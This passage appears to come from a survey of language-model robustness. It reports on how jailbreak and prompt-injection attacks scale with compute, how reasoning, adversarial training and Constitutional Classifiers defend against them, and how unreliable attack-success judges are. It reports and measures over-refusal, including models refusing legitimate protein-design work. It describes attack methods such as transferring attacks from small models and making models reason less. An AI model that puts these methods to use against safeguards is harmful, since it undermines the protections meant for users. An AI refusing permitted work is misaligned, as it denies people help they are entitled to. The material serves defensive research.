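This hope needs some caution because, when compute is counted in absolute operations, a larger model raises the line even if it is no harder to fool. A model ten times as large needs about ten times as many operations for each training round and each attack step. At a slope of 0.5, that alone raises $c$ by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The attacker does need more compute in this case, but so does everyone who runs the model. The defender's side of the comparison also leaves out the compute used to build the larger model.

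### Risk as a function of computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots in June 2026. Their *risk-compute curves* show how the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded changes with the average number of operations spent per request. They tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and fixed templates from Wei and colleagues' work on jailbreaks. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on HarmBench. The first figure in each cell is how many trillions of operations an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate, and the second is the success rate within ten steps.

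| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Most of GCG's increase came from the compute used in each step, since the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The template figure would rise slowly in any case, because it includes the program that judges each reply, which uses about the same compute whatever the target's size. The success rates are easier to interpret, and they show that size gave some protection against GCG but hardly any against templates, which needed much less compute.

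This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone is an unreliable defence and that attacks improve with more computing power. The curves leave out the defender's computing power, so they aren't enough to confirm the slopes, but they show that the type of training matters as much as the amount. In the Tulu 3 family, templates succeeded 50% of the time on the version trained on example replies, 67% after further training on preferences, and 90% after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

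Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training, which used attacks in ordinary language and nothing like GCG's gibberish.

An attacker can use less computing power against a large model by preparing the attack on a small one. Text optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on Qwen3-8B for 15% of the harmful requests, but more computing power didn't raise this share much.

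### More reasoning before the answer

Defenders can also use more computing power when a model is run. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it write more of them. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that are now obsolete. They did no adversarial training and gave the models no information about the attacks, so the defence didn't require a list of changes an attacker might make.

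In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, where an attacker had written text meant to make it give a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the model was reading. Sometimes a little extra reasoning initially made attacks more successful, probably because a model with almost no time to reason couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

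Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were about equal, at 15.6 to 16.8. Attacks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning didn't help when it was unclear what the model should refuse. An automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the wording and got general information that might be useful for good or bad purposes. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the judge's criteria and the model's own rules. This explanation is reasonable, but many real requests are ambiguous in the same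 way.

They also found that a model could reason unproductively. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the longest reasoning than on typical inputs. These inputs may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures. An attacker can also try to make a model reason less. This attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

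Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models and also found that more reasoning helped models ignore injected instructions but did not help them refuse harmful requests. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at both limits.

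Their other result, which seems to show the reverse, comes from a different measure. They counted a failure whenever unwanted content appeared anywhere in the *reasoning*, even if the final answer was fine. By this measure, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. Some decline is almost inevitable. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted token would be about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Unwanted content in the reasoning matters if an attacker can read the reasoning, or if the model calls tools while it reasons.

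McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra reasoning can help a model follow a rule only if the model can still understand the input under attack, which is more likely if its training included similar inputs. They started from Zaremba and colleagues' data, in which extra reasoning did little to protect the image-reading version of o1. Altered pictures fooled it 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

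To test the idea, they attacked three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. They added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture and measured how improbable the attacker's target reply remained after 300 steps. The instruction raised this measure from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model and hardly changed it for the second. The attack succeeded against the least robust model despite the instruction. If the same holds for text, reasoning can't replace adversarial training, because reasoning works best on models that have already had some.

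Studies from 2026 are mixed on whether more reasoning makes models more robust. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine leading reasoning models. Most did significantly better than ordinary instruction-tuned models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) instead reports that, on perturbed prompts, its measure of alignment failure rose from 20.8% at a reasoning depth of 2,048 to 33.1% at 4,096. The benefit of reasoning may also depend on writing out the steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that compress their reasoning into a few hidden states, and concludes that this doesn't automatically preserve the chance to correct an early mistake.

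Adversarial training requires extra computing power once per model, while longer reasoning requires it on every request, including harmless ones.

### From small classifiers to frontier models

Howe and colleagues measured the slopes on classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters. The leading chatbots have had far more training and usually run behind filters, and users can attack them in more ways than adding a few tokens. A chatbot's failures are also harder to identify than a change in a classifier's label. Howe and colleagues did include one chatbot task, using models that already had safety training, but didn't measure a slope for it.

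The general pattern probably extends to larger models. Attacks on chatbots also improve with more attempts, and protection against one kind of attack often doesn't cover another. But I don't expect the numbers to carry over, since they already differed between tasks and attacks within the same family of models.

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's ability, which a count of computing operations doesn't measure. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable chatbot may therefore be safer from today's attackers, but it may lose this advantage when attackers get an equally capable model.

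### Why no theory predicts the slopes

The closest thing to a theory concerns repeated independent attempts. Suppose each attempt on a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$, and $p$ varies between requests. The share of requests for which all $N$ attempts fail is the average of $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 1% for every request, that share is only about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. If $p$ averages 1% but follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, the share is $99/(99+N)$, or 9% after 1,000 attempts. The requests with the lowest $p$, on which the model is most reliable, determine how slowly the share levels off.

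*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Beta distribution to 100 attempts and predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues for a different distribution, under which the curve has no fixed exponent, and extrapolates from 100 attempts to 10,000. Both methods must first be fitted to each model's failures, and neither derives the distribution from how developers trained the model. They also don't cover attacks such as GCG, which build on earlier attempts and which Howe and colleagues used to measure the slopes.

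A toy model shows where a slope below 1 could come from. Suppose the number of separate weaknesses that an attacker can find at a cost of up to $A$ grows as $A^k$. To push the attacker's cost up to $A$, the defender has to find and fix all of them, at a cost of up to $A$ each, so the defender's total grows as $A^{k+1}$. The attacker needs only one weakness. The slope is therefore

$$s=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

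which is 0.5 if $k=1$. It reaches 1 only if $k=0$, when the number of weaknesses to fix doesn't grow at all.

Nobody knows how to calculate $k$ for a real network. It depends on how many other weaknesses disappear when training fixes one, and Howe and colleagues' results suggest that this varies with the size of the model and the position of the attacker's text. Fu and colleagues' theorem relates the lengths of attacks to one another, and Bubeck and Sellke's relates a network's size to how smooth it can be. Neither theorem covers how much computation an attacker needs to find an attack. A better search method would change the slope even if the model stayed the same. Howe and colleagues expect that training on perturbed hidden states might shift the slope in the defender's favour.

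## Must a more robust model be less useful?

A defence can make a model less useful in four ways. The model may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs that nobody has attacked, which researchers call a loss of *clean accuracy*. Safety training may weaken general abilities such as mathematics, which is the alignment tax. The model may refuse harmless requests, and the defence may need extra computing power. People often speak of a single trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but a defence can sometimes avoid one of these costs by accepting another. (CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans a task, gives up some tasks altogether.)

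### Evidence that is accurate but easy to fake

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Each example belongs to a class $y$, which is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each example also has many weak features, say 100, each equal to $0.2y$ plus random noise with variance 1.

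The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 58% of the time. But averaging 100 of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1, so the average typically lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the strong feature.

Now let an attacker change each feature by up to 0.4. Shifting every weak feature by that amount turns its mean from $0.2y$ into $-0.2y$, and the average is then right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 can't reverse its sign. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the attacker shifts all the weak features:

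| What the classifier uses | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Best combination for unattacked data | 99.2 | 9.8 |

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

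With $p=0.95$, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy is right at most 76% of the time.

The factor comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features point to different classes. Without an attack, this happens on about 5% of inputs and the strong feature is usually wrong, while under attack it happens on about 95% and the strong feature is usually right. The inputs look the same either way, so a classifier has to follow one rule for both. Trusting the weak features gains up to 5 points of clean accuracy and loses up to 95 points under attack.

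Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. Ignoring fragile patterns probably keeps a network from learning noise when data is scarce, but with more data it discards useful evidence.

### Classes that are far enough apart

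In the problem above, the two classes overlap because random noise can make an example of one class look like an example of the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proved that the conflict disappears if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker can move an input by less than $r$. The proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. If the classes are 10 units apart and an attacker moves an example by 4, it is at most 4 from its own class and at least 6 from any other, so the classifier still gets it right.

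They then measured the distances in four collections of pictures. In CIFAR-10, attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the closest two training pictures from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel. The classes in the other three collections were also separated, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

A robust and accurate classifier therefore exists for those pictures, but the proof gives no practical way to train it, because it relies on distances to every possible picture of a cat, and nobody has all of those pictures. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 93.8% and an accuracy under attack of 0%. Adversarial training changed these to 83.5% and 43.5%. The adversarially trained network got 99.8% of its unaltered training pictures right, so the loss was in generalising to new pictures.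 Yang and colleagues reduced the loss with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On pictures of house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its accuracy under attack from 51.4% to 55.2%.

Making a model more robust may partly require more from the training data, rather than making the model less useful. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that learning the most robust linear classifier can require examples close to the edge of each class, which a classifier that only has to be accurate can do without. The number of examples required depends on the dimension of the data.

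### Which case does language resemble?

For questions with a definite answer, language can resemble the separated pictures. A question and its paraphrase have the same answer, so a model can get both right. A bad definition of robustness can still create a conflict with accuracy. If a model must give the same answer after any change of one token, it will get at least one of the two questions wrong whenever adding "not" reverses the right answer.

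Requests about dangerous subjects are more like Tsipras and colleagues' overlapping classes, because harmless and malicious users can send the same words. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the lethal dose of a drug, and 10 of them intend to poison someone. Training cannot teach a model to tell these users apart from the question alone, so it can either refuse 990 harmless requests or help the 10 poisoners.

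More context helps, but an attacker can fake much of it. In ordinary traffic, a user who mentions working as a nurse probably is one, but someone planning a poisoning can type the same words. Like the weak features, such a claim is useful on average but under the attacker's control. Evidence that the attacker can't easily change, such as a verified hospital account, would be more like the strong feature.

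Other theorems derive a conflict between robustness and usefulness from continuity instead of overlap. The defense trilemma shows that a continuous and complete method of rewriting prompts must change some safe ones. In the theory of Refusal-Escape Directions, removing escape routes conflicts with usefulness. Neither result predicts how much usefulness a real chatbot would lose.

### How far does training have to move a model?

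The alignment tax is the loss of a model's other abilities when it is trained to be aligned. Developers rely on the KL penalty in preference training to limit this loss, assuming that a model that stays closer to its earlier version keeps more of its abilities.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the largest average reward that any method can reach for a given KL divergence. As in Su and colleagues' account of safety training, the ideal model multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If $p_0$ is the earlier model and $p^*$ the ideal one, the gain in average reward is exactly

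$$\lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_0)+\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p^*)\big)$$

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, a refusal earns a reward of 1, a harmful answer earns 0, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The ideal model refuses 96.7% of the time. Its average reward is 0.167 higher than the earlier model's, and its KL divergence from that model is 0.124. No model with a divergence of 0.124 or less has a higher average reward.

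This limit on reward doesn't establish that a tax must exist. Completely removing a harmful answer that starts at 20% probability takes a divergence of only $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.223, and removing one that starts at 1% takes 0.01. The calculation also applies to each request separately, so the ideal model could change its answers to harmful requests and leave its mathematics unchanged. KL divergence is also a rough stand-in for ability, since a model that swaps "help" for "assist" moves away from its earlier version without losing any ability.

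The limit is most useful for judging training methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrote the gain so they could estimate it before training from the earlier model's answers, usually with fewer than a thousand per request. They compared the limit with results for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that learns to give safe replies. Three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short of the limit on both tasks. These methods therefore move a model further than necessary for the reward they achieve, and any ability lost through that extra movement is due to the method.

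Best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ replies and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit across the whole range without making unnecessary changes to the model. But at the far end of the range it needed almost 10,000 replies to each request, which is too much computation for any ordinary service.

Errors in the reward can also make a model less useful than it needs to be. In practice, the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices, and the ideal solution magnifies that model's errors exponentially. If the reward model scores an answer 0.5 too high, training with $\lambda=0.5$ multiplies that answer's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. With $\lambda=0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. A reward model that scores refusals of suspicious-looking but harmless requests slightly too high could therefore produce a model that refuses most of them.

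The measured loss of general ability varies between methods. Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to the first few tokens lowered mathematics scores by a few points, while Ma and colleagues' training barely reduced general ability but made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Pushing the hidden state

A developer can also steer a model without training it, by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived how the benefit and the cost depend on the length $s$ of the added vector. They score behaviour from −1, if every answer is bad, to +1, if every answer is good. If the score without steering is $B_0$, the score with steering is at least

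$$\tanh\big(gs+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0\big)$$

where $g$ depends on how well the vector separates good answers from bad ones. Helpfulness is the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. In the simplest case, if this probability starts at $P_0$, it falls to at most

$$\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\left(1+\tfrac12k^2s^2\right)}$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the vector disturbs the scores of unrelated answers. The table uses $g=1$ and $k=0.5$, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to real models, with $B_0=-0.5$ and $P_0=0.8$:

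| Length of the vector | Behaviour score, at least | Helpfulness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

When the vector is short, behaviour improves roughly in proportion to its length, while helpfulness falls with the square of its length. A short vector therefore achieves most of the benefit with little loss of helpfulness, and lengthening it further mainly does damage. The square comes from the assumption that the vector acts as random noise on unrelated questions. Small random disturbances help the right answer about as often as they hurt it, so the effects proportional to the vector's length cancel on average.

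Results from experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version had the predicted shapes. A vector length of 2.5 was enough to turn a negative behaviour score positive, with a fairly small loss on multiple-choice questions. These are old models, and the result depends on the vector distinguishing good answers from bad ones for the given request. Chua and colleagues' measurements suggest that this condition can fail when an attacker disguises a request so well that the model's harm reading stays low.

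The quadratic loss also may not apply to other methods. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes many small steps and can train several behaviours at once, so it doesn't have to add random noise to everything else.

### Refusing more, or refusing better

A model can refuse more harmful requests simply by refusing more of everything. To tell this apart from real progress, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) borrows two measures from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Then

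$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

$d'$ measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and $c$ measures how reluctant the model is to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, so $d'$ is about 2.9. If its developer only lowers $c$ until it refuses 99% of harmful requests, there is a trade-off, because the model will also refuse 27% of harmless ones. If better training raises $d'$ to 4, the model can refuse 99% of harmful requests and under 5% of harmless ones, which improves on the original model in both respects.

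If every safe reply counts as a refusal, Ma and colleagues' training raised $d'$ for their Llama model from about 1.5 to 2.1. The model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it also became much more inclined to refuse.

Older tests of over-refusal no longer distinguish the best models well. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000. Across 32 models tested on OR-Bench, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran ten public test sets in August 2026 on six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered nearly all the prompts in the classic over-refusal sets, which may be partly because developers have had years to train on them.

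Refusals are also rare in ordinary conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals may have been right, because the dataset had been filtered for toxic prompts but could still contain other harmful ones.

Results are very different for specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in a set differ mainly in their target, which might be an ordinary human protein, a toxin or a protein from a dangerous microbe. In May 2026, the refusal rates of 19 models on these tasks ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

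Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling the risk levels apart. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's $J$, the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of mistaken ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest value, 0.787, but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's value was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts. Even a "correct" refusal is debatable here, since a protein that binds to a toxin might be part of a treatment.

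### A filter that became cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a defence whose drawbacks shrank. They are filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and have a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

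In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

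An improved version used a smaller model and was trained with many more examples of permitted subjects. It refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic under the same constitution, and it blocked more attacks than the prototype had in a sample of the earlier attacks. Another version, limited to chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals. These added refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

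The drop from 44% to 1.74% is strong evidence that most of the prototype's refusals were unnecessary. It doesn't show that the improved version would have withstood the same human attackers, because they targeted the prototype and never had a chance to adapt to the improved version. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

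*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) introduced a classifier that reads each reply together with the request, because attackers had learned to disguise replies so that they looked harmless on their own. This improved robustness but increased the filter's compute by half. The next version therefore screened every exchange with a classifier that needs less compute, and passed only the suspicious ones to the second classifier. If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of the traffic, the pair uses $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times as much compute as running the second on everything.

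The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers from the protected model's hidden states. The model already computes those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the probe's and classifier's scores.

| System | Computing, relative to the earlier filter | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
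|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last system adds about 1% to the cost of running a large model. Its refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic in December 2025, while the filter ran in the background.

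The amount of computing needed has clearly fallen, but the other improvements are less certain. Anthropic compares the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%. But the earlier filter in the table refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that filter is about a third, and the two middle systems refused even less than the last one.

The robustness figures are based on very few events. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier filter in 695,000 attempts and one in the final system in 198,000. If the final system had been no better than the earlier one, the expected number would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme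 found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up and disguise text. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and the other lowered it to 32%. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a worse answer, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

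### Who pays what is left

Most of this filter's original drawbacks came from the method. Better training examples removed most of the needless refusals, and the probe removed most of the computation. In terms of signal detection, the developers raised $d'$ and didn't just move the decision threshold. This is consistent with the theorems, since none of them sets a minimum refusal rate for harmless traffic in general.

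The filter's task was fairly easy, however, because hardly any ordinary conversations come near the subject of weapons. An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. If 1% of conversations concerned advanced chemistry or biology and all the refusals occurred in them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% in those conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

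*RefusalBench* suggests that refusals can be much more concentrated in practice. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, and 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals carried the same safety-policy code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the system around the model made the decision, rather than the model judging each prompt. A refusal stops an automated research task completely, so a low average refusal rate is of little help to a laboratory that designs proteins.

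Better classifiers can probably recognise more of this work as harmless, but they can't distinguish between two people who send the same words for different purposes. That part of the loss of usefulness will remain until the system has information about the user that an attacker can't fake.

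## Can current tests tell a good explanation or defence from a bad one?

Most of the evidence about jailbreaks and defences comes in the form of an attack success rate. To measure one, a tester takes requests $q$ from a test set $Q$, uses an attack to obtain answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to each request, and passes them to a judge $J$, which outputs 1 for a success:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_{q\sim Q}\big[J(q,y_i)=1\text{ for at least one }i\le n\big]$$

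The rate depends on the requests, the number of tries $n$, the attacker's budget, the judge, and the judge's definition of harm. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Risk-compute curves at least make the budget visible. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, come from comparing rates that don't measure the same thing.

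### Repeated tries and imperfect judges

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. One tester could report 1% and another 63% for the same model and attack, and both would be right. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping single-try and many-try results separate. It also criticises the common practice of making the model always choose its most probable next token, which can hide harmful answers that appear only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* calls for repeated correct answers to harmless questions for a similar reason.

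Judges add errors of their own. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. If 2% of attacks really succeed, the measured rate is

$$0.90\times0.02+0.05\times0.98=0.067$$

or 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the counted successes are false. If a new defence halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 5.9%.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate as $(0.067-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=0.02$, or 2%. But a small mistake about the judge's error rates can change the result a lot. If the tester thought the judge wrongly flagged 6% of failures instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 0.8%.

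Repeated tries make at least one false alarm much more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 100 tries against a model that never gives a harmful answer will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time.

### How wrong are the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against people. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had scored as harmful, and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful.

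False alarms affected some attacks more than others. Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request, looked like the strongest attack in one comparison. It ranked weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed.

They then tried four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, and found them little better than guessing. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful answer got a higher score than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

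The "coin flip" in the title slightly understates how well the judges perform. The sample contained only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The study also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it didn't flag. Still, the hard cases often decide which of two attacks looks stronger.

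Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, built a judge for such cases. JailMeter splits an answer into short pieces and selects those that bear on the original request. It scores the selection by

$$s_{\text{rel}}-\beta(1-s_{\text{con}})$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how well the selection answers the request, $s_{\text{con}}$ measures how free it is of irrelevant material, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for such material. It revises the selection until the score stops rising or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Only then does it decide whether the attack succeeded.

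To test it, they applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions, collected answers from GPT-4o mini (an old model) and removed the obvious refusals. They labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. The table compares JailMeter with four other ways of judging, including a method that relies on the filter Llama Guard and one from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge flagged. The first column follows from the published figures (all in per cent):

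| Judge | Success rate it would report | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard method | 0 | – | 0 | 77.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 8 | 69.2 | 25.7 | 80.9 |
| HarmBench prompt | 34 | 52.7 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| JailbreakRadar | 92 | 23.6 | 98.6 | 29.1 |
| JailMeter | 22 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 97.3 |

The human labels give a rate of 22%. Depending on the judge, the reported rate could range from 0% to 92% on nearly the same set of answers. Much of this difference doesn't show up in accuracy. The Llama Guard method found none of the 73 real successes, but it was still right 77.9% of the time because most of the answers were failures.

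JailMeter's impressive 97.3% measures agreement with one definition of success, which Huang and colleagues chose and applied themselves. They require a complete answer that fits the original request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, along with instructions that wouldn't work but were given in an attempt to comply. An answer that gives half the steps with many warnings could therefore count as a success under this definition but not under Huang and colleagues'. Some of the rival judges were built to apply a different definition from the one they were scored against.

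Attackers can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the underlying model and the wording of its instructions. Huang and colleagues accept that JailMeter may be vulnerable too.

### Small test sets and hidden settings

Even with a perfect judge, measured attack success rates would be very noisy because the test sets are small. Common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 45%, a tester would need about 1,560 separate prompts for each of the two models.

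Small technical choices also change the measured success rate of an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable settings, such as different number formats for the weights and slightly different conversation templates. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When they compared two popular judges on more than five million answers, the measured rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. A defence can easily appear ten points better because its developers used a different template or judge.

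Beyer and colleagues recommend several remedies, most of which take little extra work. These are reporting uncertainty, comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate, using more than one judge, and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. But *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, found no consensus on how to carry it out.

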